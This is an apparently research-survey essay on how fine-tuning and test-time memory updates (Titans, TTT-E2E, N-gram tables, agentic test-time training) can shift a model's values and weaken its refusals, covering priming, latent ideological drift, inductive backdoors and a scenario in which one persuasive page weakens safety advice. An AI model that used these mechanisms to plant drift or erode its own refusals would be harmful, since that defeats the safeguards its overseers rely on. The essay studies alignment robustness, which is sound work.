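*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) measures how training on a single text affects a model's unrelated answers. The researchers used a language model to generate 1,320 short texts, ranging from plain facts to random words, each containing one of 12 keywords. In one text, people associate joy with the colour vermilion. The researchers inserted one text at a time into a model's ordinary training, usually for 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight items. After training on the vermilion text, the model also used "vermilion" to describe sand, polluted water and human skin.

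They call this spread priming and measure it as the average, over related prompts, of

P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt).

If the probability of "vermilion" after a prompt about the colour of sand rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio for that prompt is 100. The memorisation score is calculated the same way, but with the original text as the prompt.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in its text before training. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand tended to cause priming, while more predictable ones caused very little. This pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. In PaLM 2, it appeared after only three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart.

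Surprise can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), facts that conflicted with a model's knowledge spread more than mundane facts or randomly jumbled ones, even though jumbled text is also very surprising. Conflict with what the model already knows therefore seems to matter too.

A model can also memorise a text with little effect on its responses in unrelated contexts, an effect called priming. When Sun, Aksitov and colleagues discarded the largest 8 per cent of parameter changes, priming in PaLM 2 fell by a median of 96 per cent, while memorisation stayed largely intact. In the first few training steps, memorisation and priming rose together in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. The researchers could not explain the mechanism.

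The link between surprise and priming was much weaker when the same texts were put in the prompt instead of being used for training. This suggests that stored facts would spread more in designs that update pretrained weights, such as TTT-E2E, than in designs whose memory works like context. But TTT-E2E usually reads a passage once and averages its gradients over about 1,000 tokens, which would dilute the effect of any one sentence. The experiment also measured word probabilities, so applying its results to values requires a further inference.

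### Value changes after factual training

Training on factual material can shift a model's measured values. *VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models on mathematics, medical and legal data and found changes on four scales, including individualism against collectivism and traditional against progressive gender roles. The test has 60 questions. A model answers each one 20 times, and GPT-4o compares every answer with a fixed reference answer and picks the one closer to a given value, such as individualism. If the model's answers win 12 of 20 comparisons before training and 14 afterwards, its win rate on that question has risen from 0.6 to 0.7.

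In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two models on mathematics problems and scored how far each moved from its original values. They also trained the models on versions of the data that a model had rewritten to express different values while keeping the facts.

| Model and training | Value drift | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-0.6B, before training | 0 | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.119 | 38.1% |
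| Qwen3-0.6B, adjusted data | 0.078 | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0 | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.077 | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, adjusted data | 0.044 | 57.6% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the drift to hidden biases in the training data. That is plausible for legal or medical text, but mathematics problems contain few views on gender roles or religion. A change in the length or tone of the answers might also have affected GPT-4o's choices. The smaller model drifted more than the larger one although it improved less at mathematics, so drift did not simply follow the amount learned.

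The adjusted data provide better evidence that the text's framing matters, since drift fell by 35 and 43 per cent with almost no effect on accuracy. But the researchers found the adjustment by searching for a value profile that gave high accuracy and low drift, so part of the improvement may be specific to their test.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat provide a stronger case in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* because they made the kind of swap described above. They trained GPT-4.1 on economics questions with either left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The training data was factually defensible and covered only economics, but the model's views on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste also shifted left or right to match the answers, while its general capabilities remained intact.

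Fine-tuning on even a list of names can change a model's behaviour broadly. The online post *weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes models fine-tuned on 19th-century bird names that are no longer used. The models then behaved as if it were the 19th century in other ways too, and gave the number of US states as 38. They had generalised from the period when people used the names, although the training data did not state it.

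These results show that training on narrow content can broadly change a model's stance. They all come from repeated training on small datasets with a consistent slant. The closest equivalent at test time would be a long text with one point of view, such as a political party's archive. A mixed collection of documents would push the weights in several directions, and some of the effects might cancel out.

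### Training examples with large gradients

Some examples damage alignment much more than others. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, ranked harmless training examples by the size of the gradient that each produced,

G_i = ‖∇ℓ(x_i, y_i; θ₀)‖,

where x_i is a request, y_i is the target answer and θ₀ holds the aligned model's weights before fine-tuning. They then trained models on 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly, a set of instructions and answers. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely.

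| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 3,000 with moderate gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| 3,000 at random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| 3,000 with the largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The difference persisted when the researchers trained models on four datasets in turn. On average across the four stages, Qwen2.5 answered 36.7 per cent of harmful requests unsafely with ordinary fine-tuning and 10.2 per cent when it trained only on examples with moderate gradients.

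Many of the examples with the largest gradients were classification tasks or questions with short answers, not strange or offensive text. Target answers in this group averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the moderate group. Aligned models tend to give long answers, so the model gave a one-word target a low probability, which produced a large error.

Averaging may explain some of the difference in gradient size. If the gradients of separate tokens point in unrelated directions, averaging over n tokens shrinks the overall gradient by a factor of √n. Going from 11.5 to 54.6 tokens would then reduce it by a factor of 2.2, compared with the measured factor of 4.3.

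Memorisation probably doesn't cause this drift, because a short classification label contains nothing that would teach a model to answer harmful requests. Bach and colleagues suggest that training on examples with such labels partly reverses the model's alignment training. After training on them, the models' output probabilities were closer to those of the original pretrained models. The evidence from gradients is weaker. In the final layer, larger gradients tended to point more towards the pretrained weights, but the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.41, and middle layers showed no such effect.

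The researchers also tried gradient clipping, which caps the size of each gradient but keeps its direction. It lowered Qwen2.5's rate of unsafe answers only from 36.7 to 31.2 per cent. They conclude that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the steps. However, their optimiser already rescales updates according to the recent size of the gradients, so clipping may have changed the steps very little.

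Studies of individual tokens link large gradients to forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies "confident conflicts", where a model assigns a high probability to one token but the training text contains another. Excluding tokens that ranked in the lowest 15 per cent for both probability and uncertainty nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) also excludes tokens to which the model assigns a low probability.

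Confidence matters because two equally unlikely tokens can produce different gradients. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.01. If the model gives the other 0.99 to a single alternative, the gradient on the token scores has length 1.40. If it spreads the 0.99 evenly over 99 alternatives, the length is 0.995. The loss is the same in both cases, but only the confident model made a strong prediction that the update has to reverse. Both papers are about models losing capabilities, not values.

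### Would a surprise-driven memory favour the same content?

Titans tends to write tokens with larger gradients more strongly to memory. Behrouz and colleagues based this surprise rule on the idea that people remember events that violate their expectations.

The rule and the fine-tuning results together suggest a risk. If the content with the largest gradients moves a model's alignment most, a surprise-driven memory might favour that content. For example, a cautious assistant might read 500 pages of routine engineering notes and one page that argues for skipping safety checks. Its memory might store the unusual page much more strongly than the routine ones, so that page could have an outsized effect on later advice.

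This is an inference, and it could fail because the two gradients measure different errors. Titans scales each key to length one, so for a memory consisting of a single matrix M, the size of the gradient is

‖∇ℓ‖ = 2‖Mk − v‖.

The gradient depends only on the error in recalling the value v from the key k, so a shocking sentence produces almost no gradient if the memory already recalls it well. Near the start of a document, even a dull sentence can produce a large gradient, because the memory has not yet stored anything from the text. In fine-tuning, by contrast, the gradient depends on how far the training text departs from the model's own predictions. Recall error and prediction error may still overlap, since unusual text probably tends to produce unusual activations that the memory recalls poorly.

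The gradients also cover different parameters. Bach and colleagues calculated theirs over the model's weights, including those that support refusals, whereas Titans calculates them only over its memory. Suppose one passage has a gradient of size 10 on the rest of the model and 1 on the memory, and another has gradients of 2 and 5 respectively. The first has the larger total gradient, but the second changes the memory more.

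Another reason to doubt that memorising text would cause drift is that the memory is separate from the rest of the model. A large write leaves the weights in other layers unchanged, so it can affect a refusal only through the vectors that the memory passes on. The outer loop could also train Titans to store surprising but useless text only weakly, though that training doesn't specifically protect the model's values.

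The evidence from Dolly is a particularly poor match for Titans. Dolly's high-gradient examples stood out for their short answers, but Titans calculates a gradient for each token and doesn't average over an answer. The inference also assumes that the memory stores what its recall loss describes. Experiments with reversed gradients in related TTT layers give some reason to doubt this.

The fine-tuning evidence justifies testing Titans for this effect but only weakly suggests that it would occur. The evidence applies more strongly to TTT-E2E, which uses a next-token loss to update MLPs that also carry trained behaviour. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* reports that next-token training on the prompt alone weakened refusals in several smaller models but changed them little in larger ones.

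A direct test would need a post-trained Titans model. Researchers could take two documents that argue for opposite values but produce equally large writes to memory. They would give the model each document separately, remove it from the attention window, and ask the same questions. If the answers moved in opposite directions, the memory would have carried the difference. Comparing these documents with less surprising ones that make the same arguments would show whether surprise increased the effect.

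### An agent that trains on its own transcript

Content can also gain influence through repetition, especially when the model writes some of its own training text. *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies this in agents that keep training throughout a task, using a method called Agentic Test-Time Training (aTTT).

The agent alternates between acting and receiving an observation from its environment. Every five steps, the system takes two gradient steps on the next-token loss for a recent piece of text. The changes go into a LoRA adapter, which keeps them until it resets at the end of the task. The researchers compared three sources of training text: the agent's latest reasoning and action, the latest observation, and a short summary of progress that the base model writes.

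Training can create a loop because each update affects the actions that produce the next piece of training text. Suppose a stuck agent repeats a useless action with probability 0.6 at each step. It has about a 0.6 per cent chance of doing so ten times in a row. If training on its repetitions raises the per-step probability to 0.9, that chance rises to about 35 per cent. A fixed-weight agent can already repeat itself by imitating its context, and weight updates could add to this effect.

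Wang and colleagues measure repetition by comparing the words in each new training text with those in every earlier one from the same task. For two texts with word sets A and B, the overlap is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in total. If one text contains "take", "soap", "from" and "counter", and another contains "take", "soap", "from" and "cabinet", they share three of five words, so the overlap is 0.6. The repetition score is the highest overlap with any earlier text. With Qwen3.5-9B, it rose early in failed tasks and stayed high, while successful tasks kept producing newer text.

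Simply skipping repetitive texts would also discard any new information in them. aTTT instead reduces the weight of repeated tokens in the loss:

w = max(0.05, 1 / (1 + f)).

To find f, the system counts how often each three-token sequence containing the token appeared in earlier training texts and takes the largest count. The token's weight is 1 if none of these sequences has appeared before, and falls to 0.25 if the most frequent one has appeared three times.

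The researchers tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of 140 household tasks in a text-based simulation, with up to 50 steps per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Training text and method | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No test-time training | 1.9 | 22.4 | 50.7 |
| Training only before the task | 2.6 | 22.6 | 52.4 |
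| Agent's own output, equal weights | 2.1 | 22.1 | 53.1 |
| Agent's own output, aTTT | 3.6 | 24.3 | 55.7 |
| Observations, equal weights | 4.3 | 21.7 | 51.0 |
| Observations, aTTT | 4.5 | 25.0 | 55.5 |
| Summaries, equal weights | 4.5 | 25.5 | 52.1 |
| Summaries, aTTT | 4.8 | 26.7 | 54.3 |

In one task, the agent had to put two bars of soap in a bin. Without training, it kept picking them up and putting them back on the counter until it ran out of steps. With aTTT, it took one bar to the bin, returned for the other and finished in 14 steps.

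On 150 problems from SWE-bench Lite, where agents fix bugs in real software projects, aTTT raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 35.6 to 38.4 per cent and that of Qwen3.5-27B from 57.8 to 62.7 per cent. The larger model had gained little on the shorter ALFWorld tasks. Its training texts were about six times as repetitive on SWE-bench Lite as on ALFWorld, which fits the idea that aTTT helps most when a capable agent gets stuck during a long task.

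Two comparisons suggest that the weight updates provided a benefit that simpler methods did not. With aTTT, which trains the model on summaries, Qwen3.5-9B had a success rate of 54.3 per cent on ALFWorld. Putting the summaries in its prompt instead gave 49.3 per cent, and penalising repeated words during generation gave 49.7 per cent.

The evidence that repetition makes training harmful is less direct. Training with equal weights never reduced success on ALFWorld by more than 0.7 points compared with no training. The benefit of reweighting is also uncertain in some cases, such as Qwen3.5-9B trained on its own output, where the gain was 2.6 points with a standard error of about 2.4. For training on observations, the gain was 4.5 points with a standard error of about 1.6. The SWE-bench Lite results compare aTTT only with no training, so they don't show whether reweighting helped there.

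The models' output probabilities give a clearer sign of a self-reinforcing loop. In failed tasks, the KL divergence from the base model rose above 2.0 when all tokens had equal weight but stayed below 0.5 with aTTT. Training on repeated text therefore moved the model much further from its starting behaviour, though overall success changed little. Wang and colleagues do not claim that repetition alone causes agents to fail.

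These updates reduced one kind of drift, the loss of progress during a long task. The experiments did not measure values. An agent could complete more tasks while becoming more deceptive or less willing to refuse, and neither success rates nor KL divergence can show whether that happened.

In other designs, the amount of value drift that repetition could cause would depend on the loss. Further copies of a text should add less in Titans than in In-Place TTT. aTTT is designed to limit the effect of repetition, but it gives new text full weight regardless of what that text recommends. If an agent using aTTT trained on a persuasive email that appeared ten times, the tokens in the tenth copy would have a weight of 0.1, while the new sequences in the first copy would have a weight of 1.

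## Does confining updates to one module confine the drift?

Updating a pretrained MLP can damage trained behaviour because the same matrices hold both that behaviour and the new content. One precaution is to update only a separate memory and keep every other weight fixed. What the model learned in training and stored in the fixed weights, including the tendency to refuse dangerous requests, should then remain intact.

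Confining updates to one memory module keeps the other weights fixed, but the model's behaviour can still change. A layer's output depends on its input as well as its weights, and the memory changes the input to every later layer. It has to, because otherwise it could not affect the model's answers. How much the behaviour drifts depends on how far these effects spread and whether they build up as the model keeps writing.

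### Weight change and input change

In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu separates the two causes with an exact formula. If K is a layer's input and W its weights, the layer's output is Y = KW. If Δ stands for the change between an earlier time and a later one, then

ΔY = K_old ΔW + ΔK W_new.

The first term is the effect of changing the weights while keeping the old input. The second is the effect of changing the input while using the new weights. In a frozen layer the first term is zero, but the second can still be large.

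Suppose a frozen layer computes a score using the weights 2 and −1, and the model refuses if the score is positive and complies if it is negative. For the input (2, 1), the score is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, so the model refuses. If an update to a memory module earlier in the network changes the input to (1, 2.5), the score becomes 2 × 1 − 1 × 2.5 = −0.5, and the model complies. The layer's weights are fixed, so the whole change of −3.5 comes from the change in its input.

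The formula also shows a limitation of some methods for editing facts in a model. AlphaEdit, for example, restricts weight changes to those that have no effect on a set of inputs chosen for preservation. As Wu points out, this controls only the first term. The protection no longer fully applies once earlier layers produce different inputs.

A change in the input can grow or shrink as it passes through the network. After 46 later layers, it would be 9.4 times as large if each layer enlarged it by 5 per cent, and less than a tenth of its original size if each reduced it by 5 per cent. The size of a write is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on the output.

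### Seven tasks and three ways of writing

Wu measured these effects in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 48-layer model with about 125 billion parameters outside its N-gram table. The table has 320 million rows, and the model reads 16 of them for each token at its second layer. The model learned to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, from 5,000 training examples each: Northern Sami, Navajo, Armenian, Gulf Arabic, Albanian, Macedonian and Amharic.

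The experiment compared three places to store what the model learned. One version changed only the table rows that the current task's text used. Another, shared LoRA, trained a single adapter through all seven tasks. The third, merged LoRA, trained a new adapter for each task and merged it into the model's weights before the next task began. All three saw the same examples in the same order.

After each task, Wu gave the model the same 128 mathematics problems and 64 programming problems, none used in training. The table below shows how far the activations just before the output layer had moved from the original model's. It also shows how many problems each version solved after the seventh task. The original model solved 71 mathematics problems and 51 programming problems.

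| Method | Mathematics drift, task 1 | Mathematics drift, task 7 | Code drift, task 1 | Code drift, task 7 | Mathematics solved | Code solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| N-gram table | 25% | 26% | 13% | 15% | 68 | 55 |
| Merged LoRA | 45% | 64% | 25% | 35% | 94 | 55 |
| Shared LoRA | 46% | 97% | 25% | 39% | 32 | 52 |

The model that wrote its updates to the table drifted least, and its drift barely grew after the first task. Its behaviour also changed the least. It failed ten mathematics problems that the original model had solved and solved seven that the original had failed. In programming, it solved every problem the original had solved and four more.

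The model trained with merged LoRA solved 23 more mathematics problems than the original, even though its activations on mathematics moved by 64 per cent, so drift should not be read as damage. Much of the variation in the mathematics scores came from answers that the marking program could not parse. There were 56 such answers before training, 33 after merged LoRA and 96 after shared LoRA.

The table's effects grew through the frozen layers. On mathematics, drift was zero at layer 1, before the model reads the table, then 4 per cent at layer 12, 9 per cent at layer 24 and 35 per cent at layer 36. In the last layer's MLP block, the input had moved by 22 per cent and the output by 75 per cent, each relative to its own original size. The frozen layers' weights had not changed, so all of this drift came from changed inputs.

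The location of the updates may not explain all of the table version's advantage over LoRA. The table version trained only 8 to 24 million parameters per task, whereas a LoRA adapter had 2.79 billion. It also learned less, and by the end it answered 57 per cent of the test questions in the seven languages correctly, compared with 66 per cent for shared LoRA and 69 per cent for merged LoRA. A LoRA adapter small enough to learn equally little might also have caused less drift. The results come from one task order and one training run per method.

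### How drift accumulates

How far repeated updates move an activation depends on their directions. Suppose the update from each of seven tasks moves an activation by a distance of 1. If the moves point the same way, the activation ends up 7 from where it started. If they are at right angles to each other, it ends up √7, or about 2.65, away. If each move reverses the one before, it ends up 1 away.

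Wu measures this with the ratio

R = (squared length of the total change) / (sum of the squared lengths of the separate changes).

In the example, R is 7 for aligned moves, 1 for moves at right angles and about 0.14 for moves that alternate. A value below 1 means the changes partly cancel. The table shows the measured ratios and, for each, how far from the start seven moves of length 1 would end up at that ratio, which is √(7R).

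| Method | R, mathematics | R, code | Equivalent distance, mathematics | Equivalent distance, code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| N-gram table | 0.145 | 0.190 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Merged LoRA | 0.405 | 0.405 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Shared LoRA | 0.559 | 0.392 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Every distance is below 2.65, so successive LoRA updates also undid some of each other's effects. They did so less completely than the table updates, and each LoRA update was larger. If the updates had neither cancelled nor reinforced each other (R = 1), mathematics drift would have reached 69 per cent for the table, 101 per cent for merged LoRA and 130 per cent for shared LoRA.

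In the table version, cancellation did not return the activations to their original values. After the first task, each further task moved the mathematics activations by about 26 per cent on average, but their distance from the original model stayed between 21 and 26 per cent throughout. The activations seem to have kept changing while staying at a fairly steady distance from their original values.

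The model's drift stayed low partly because all seven tasks together changed only 0.21 per cent of the table's rows, and general text rarely uses those rows. If a text uses no changed rows up to and including a given token, the activations for that token are exactly the same as before at every layer. LoRA does not guarantee this, because it alters the calculations in every layer for every input. Training a shared adapter on a new task also overwrites the matrices that earlier tasks shaped, while merging adds each new change to the earlier ones.

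Wu concludes that the table's effect on the base model is bounded and does not accumulate. Seven tasks are too few to establish this for a system that runs for years, and code drift had already risen from 13 to 15 per cent. All seven tasks also taught word inflection in the same format. A more varied stream of text would change more of the table rows that ordinary text uses.

### Interference between stored tasks

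With the table, activations moved much less on general text than on the tasks the model had learned. Wu compared the activations on each task's questions at two points, just after the model had learned that task and at the end of the sequence. On average they had moved by 39 per cent for the table, 38 per cent for shared LoRA and 30 per cent for merged LoRA.

Predictions on the earlier tasks also got worse. The loss on correct answers rose by 0.305 for the table, 0.300 for shared LoRA and 0.157 for merged LoRA. A rise of 0.305 means that the typical probability of a correct token fell to about 74% of its earlier value. Across the 18 combinations of task and method, the loss rose more where the task's own activations had drifted more (rank correlation 0.85). Drift on general mathematics and code did not predict forgetting.

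The cause is that different tasks rewrote some of the same rows. Each task used between 51,000 and 150,000 rows and shared 1,277 to 4,911 of them with earlier tasks. The shared rows included those for the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each message and marks whose turn it is. Every task rewrote these rows. At layer 9, activations had moved by 31 per cent on questions from the learned tasks but by only 4 per cent on general mathematics.

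A smaller experiment with Llama-3-8B gave a similar pattern. That model has no N-gram table, so Wu added an empty one. Writing to it moved activations by 5 per cent on general mathematics and 7 per cent on code, less than writing to Qwen's pretrained table did, but by 59 per cent on the learned tasks. An empty memory may disturb the base model less because the model doesn't depend on the memory's original contents, but what it stores can still interfere.

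The chat template also raises a doubt about the low drift on general text. Wu presented the mathematics and programming problems without the template, but a dangerous request to an assistant would normally arrive inside it. The model would read the rewritten template rows just before starting its answer, where a refusal usually begins. The drift figures of 26 and 15 per cent may therefore understate the change on such requests. This is an inference, because the experiment did not measure refusals or any other expression of values.

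### The same table with a different writer

Wu tested Delta N-gram, which writes to a patch on the table, on the same model and the same seven tasks, and measured drift on the same general problems with the same formula. The final activations are therefore reasonably comparable across the two papers, but the methods of writing are very different. The first experiment trained the table by gradient descent on labelled answers, whereas in the second, a writer trained only on ordinary text made 35,000 writes.

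| Measure after seven tasks | Gradient training of the table | Delta N-gram |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drift on mathematics, before the output layer | 26% | 42% |
| Drift on code, before the output layer | 15% | 24% |
| Drift on learned tasks since learning them | 39% | 18% |
| Change in accuracy on learned tasks | −7.3 points | −0.3 points |
| Test questions answered correctly | 57% | 28% |

Delta N-gram had more general drift and much smaller later losses, but it had learned little that it could lose. Writing a task's examples slightly reduced the number of correct answers on that task, by 12 out of 448 across all seven tasks. The small later losses therefore show only that new writes did not disturb whatever was already there.

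Even within one model, a change entering at layer 2 can shrink or grow with depth, depending on the update method and the text. With gradient training, mathematics drift was small in the early layers and grew towards the end. With Delta N-gram, it was 198 per cent at layer 2 after the first task and fell to about 42 per cent by the output layer. Code drift started at 1 to 3 per cent and grew to 24 per cent as attention spread changes from other positions. Because drift varies this much with depth, 198 per cent at layer 2 in one paper should not be compared with 26 per cent before the output in another.

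Wu traced most of the early mathematics drift to eight rows out of 320 million. Every mathematics prompt ended with a colon and a line break, and the same pair of tokens appeared in every example from the seven language tasks. Each language task therefore changed the eight rows for that pair 5,000 times. The changes reached 4 to 12 times the size of the original rows by the end of the first task, so the drift did not grow afterwards.

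Clearing those eight changes reduced mathematics drift from 188 to 3 per cent at layer 2, and from 42 to 19 per cent before the output layer. It also removed nearly all of the memory's improvement on mathematics answers. The memory had lowered the loss from 0.904 to 0.846, and clearing the rows raised it to 0.902. A shared formatting pattern can thus let one task affect an unrelated one, even when a memory changes only a tiny share of its contents.

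Similar rows may explain the sudden drift after the first task in the gradient experiment, but that experiment did not trace drift to individual rows. Wu proposes limiting the size of each change relative to the original row. This would restrict the disturbance at layer 2, but nobody has tested how much of the benefit it would preserve.

The follow-up also tested a writer that reads new text with its current memory in place, so what it has already stored can influence what it stores next. The version of Titans that feeds its memory through attention has a similar loop. No runaway drift appeared over 35,000 writes, and the final drift was slightly lower than with the first writer, at 40 per cent on mathematics and 23 per cent on code. This is encouraging for numerical stability, but a stable loop could still gradually favour one attitude over another.

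### Choosing what to overwrite inside the memory

If shared rows cause much of the trouble, a system might avoid changing them. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tested this idea in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They replaced the MLP in the 12th of its 22 layers with a memory of one million slots, then trained the model on 1,000 facts in sequence.

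One method ranks memory slots by how often the model uses them on the new text compared with ordinary text, and updates only the top 500. After this training, the model's score on a separate set of factual questions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for LoRA and 89 per cent for full fine-tuning. The model also learned more of the new facts with this method.

Updating every slot that the new text used caused serious forgetting, even though all the changes stayed inside the memory. Lin and colleagues suggest that some slots serve general purposes, such as handling grammar. In their experiment, protection against forgetting depended on which slots were updated as well as on confining the updates to one module. The main comparison used a different optimiser for the memory than for the other methods, but updating the memory still caused less forgetting when all the methods used the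 same optimiser.

Other work on memory tables had similar results. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) added memory modules to an existing 0.5-billion-parameter model and taught it new facts with little forgetting. *EngramEdit* (2026) edited facts in an N-gram memory while discouraging changes to entries that other text reuses, and largely preserved unrelated knowledge. These experiments measured knowledge and skills, but a slot that rarely matters for ordinary text could still matter for refusing an unusual and dangerous request. A ranking based on ordinary text would mark that slot as safe to overwrite.

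### Where alignment sits in the network

The risk a memory poses to alignment may depend on which layers hold it. *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah et al., 2025) proposes a fine-tuning method called AlignGuard-LoRA and defines alignment-critical parameters as those that affect refusals unusually strongly when changed. According to the paper, updates to these parameters concentrate in layers 25 to 30 of a 30-layer model, while updates for new tasks concentrate in layers 12 to 20.

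This is weak evidence for a general rule. The main text doesn't explain how the researchers measured the distribution. They tested their method only on Llama 3, whose 8-billion-parameter version has 32 layers, not 30. The method identifies sensitive directions from the loss on the new task, so a direction can score highly because it matters for the task, even if it doesn't matter for safety. AlignGuard-LoRA reduced the loss of alignment by up to half in their tests, but it could do that even if alignment weren't concentrated in the deepest layers.

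A more direct test points to the middle of the network. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. MLP weights restored far more refusals than attention weights did. In one model, on 30 harmful requests, MLP weights restored 19 refusals and attention weights restored 5. Six searches added MLP weights in blocks of four layers, choosing the most useful block at each step, and all six chose layers 8 to 11 first.

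That block of layers was far from sufficient on its own, restoring at most 10 of 30 refusals, and no more than 2 in one of the two model families. The blocks also interacted. In one search, six blocks produced 24 refusals, but adding the seventh reduced that to 19. The same weights can therefore help or hinder refusals depending on the layers around them, so it is hard to treat any group of frozen layers as a self-contained store of safe behaviour.

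Studies of activations give a range of answers:

- Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, found that the effect of preference training centred on layer 8 of a 16-layer model, using 80 pairs of answers.
- *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) reports that safe and unsafe examples separate most clearly in layers 15 to 23 and less clearly in the deepest layers, 24 and 25.
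- *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) examines where fine-tuning changes activations more on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The difference peaked in layers 20 to 26 of a 3-billion-parameter model and 15 to 19 of a 7-billion-parameter model.
- Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026), in *MENTIS*, compared four pairs of models before and after preference training. The largest changes fell in middle to late layers, at a depth that varied with the architecture.

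These results measure different things, so they don't flatly contradict one another. The weights that help produce a refusal may sit in one layer, while the activations that best distinguish harmful requests appear several layers later. Fine-tuning may do the most damage somewhere else, as in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, which pointed to the last MLP layers. The studies point to middle and late layers more than early ones, but they don't support a single location for all models.

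Freezing the layers where a behavior is located may not protect it, even if the location is correct. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that freezing the layers where they had located refusal did not preserve it when training changed other layers. Freezing did help against small amounts of accidental contamination.

### A memory that every later layer reads

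If a memory feeds into the network at layer 2, as the N-gram table does, almost every layer that might carry alignment comes after it. Updates to the memory can't overwrite the weights in those later layers, but they can change the inputs to all of them. Moving alignment deeper would provide no obvious protection, because drift can grow as it passes through the layers, as it did on code.

Updating a memory module doesn't change the activations of earlier layers on a fixed input. But if those layers detect that a request is harmful, that signal still has to pass through or around the memory before it can produce a refusal. In the example with the weights 2 and −1, the frozen layer could still be computing the function it learned in training, but on an input that no longer represents the request in the same way.

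The location of the updates matters more directly for TTT-E2E, which updates MLPs in the last quarter of its blocks (layers 25 to 32 in a 32-layer model). If Das and colleagues are right, the design changes weights in the region most important for alignment, and both terms of Wu's formula apply there. If the relevant weights are mostly in layers 8 to 11, as the work by Zong and colleagues suggests, they stay unchanged, but the updated MLPs could still alter the signals coming from those layers.

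Titans falls between these cases. Its memory is separate from the pretrained MLPs, and its output reaches attention or later layers in all three versions, so the formula for weight change and input change applies to it. The percentages from the N-gram experiments do not apply, because the two kinds of memory differ in what they store, how they store it and how long they keep it.

In Wu's first experiment, an optimiser trained the table on labelled examples, one task after another, and the changes carried over between tasks. Titans updates its memory without labels as it processes a sequence, and in the standard design that memory resets with each new sequence. So the flat drift over seven tasks is not evidence that a Titans memory would remain stable through a long document, or through many documents if an operator removed the reset.

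Titans also lacks what best protected general text in the N-gram model, where writes to the table don't affect a text that uses none of the changed rows. A Titans memory is a small neural network that uses all its weights for every query, so a write about one subject can slightly change what the memory returns for another. Its keys may overlap little in practice, but there is no guarantee that they won't overlap at all.

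However, the later layers of Titans train alongside a memory that constantly changes, whereas Qwen's trained with a table that stayed fixed during use. Titans may therefore handle changed inputs better, at least on the kinds of text and tasks it was trained on. It is unknown whether that tolerance would extend to refusals, because neither N-gram paper measured values and the Titans experiments tested only skills.

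## How do forgetting and resets change drift over time?

Titans starts each sequence with a fresh memory, while the N-gram table in Wu's experiments kept its changes from one task to the next. How far a model drifts over months therefore depends on what it loses as well as what it stores. Researchers use "forgetting" for three different losses. Overwriting occurs when new training damages an old skill by changing the weights that support it. Decay occurs when a forget gate deliberately shrinks a memory's contents at each update. A reset returns the fast weights to their starting values.

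Suppose training sets a fast weight to 2, and the model refuses a dangerous request whenever this weight is above 1. Reading a long document moves the weight to 0.5, so the model complies. A reset would return the weight to 2 and restore the refusal. A forget gate that halved the weight would move it to 0.25 and leave the model compliant, because forget gates pull weights towards zero rather than towards their trained values.

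Overwriting can therefore remove trained values, although later text can also overwrite drift that earlier text caused. A reset removes acquired drift and restores whatever the starting weights held. Decay gradually removes acquired drift, but it also removes any trained content in the memory's starting weights. In the update formula that Behrouz and colleagues derive for Titans, the starting weights M₀ contribute only β_t M₀ after t tokens, where

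β_t = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_t)

and each α is the forget gate's value at one token. A memory that starts at zero has no trained content to lose in this way.

All of these losses can occur while the slow weights stay fixed. TTT-E2E and the design in *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) both keep their trained starting values and update a working copy. A trained tendency can disappear from the working copy halfway through a document and return when the copy is reset for the next one. The loss persists across documents only if the operator stops resetting the copy or merges its changed weights into the slow weights. Ordinary fine-tuning has no working copy, so it overwrites the weights that every later conversation will use.

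### Why new training damages old skills

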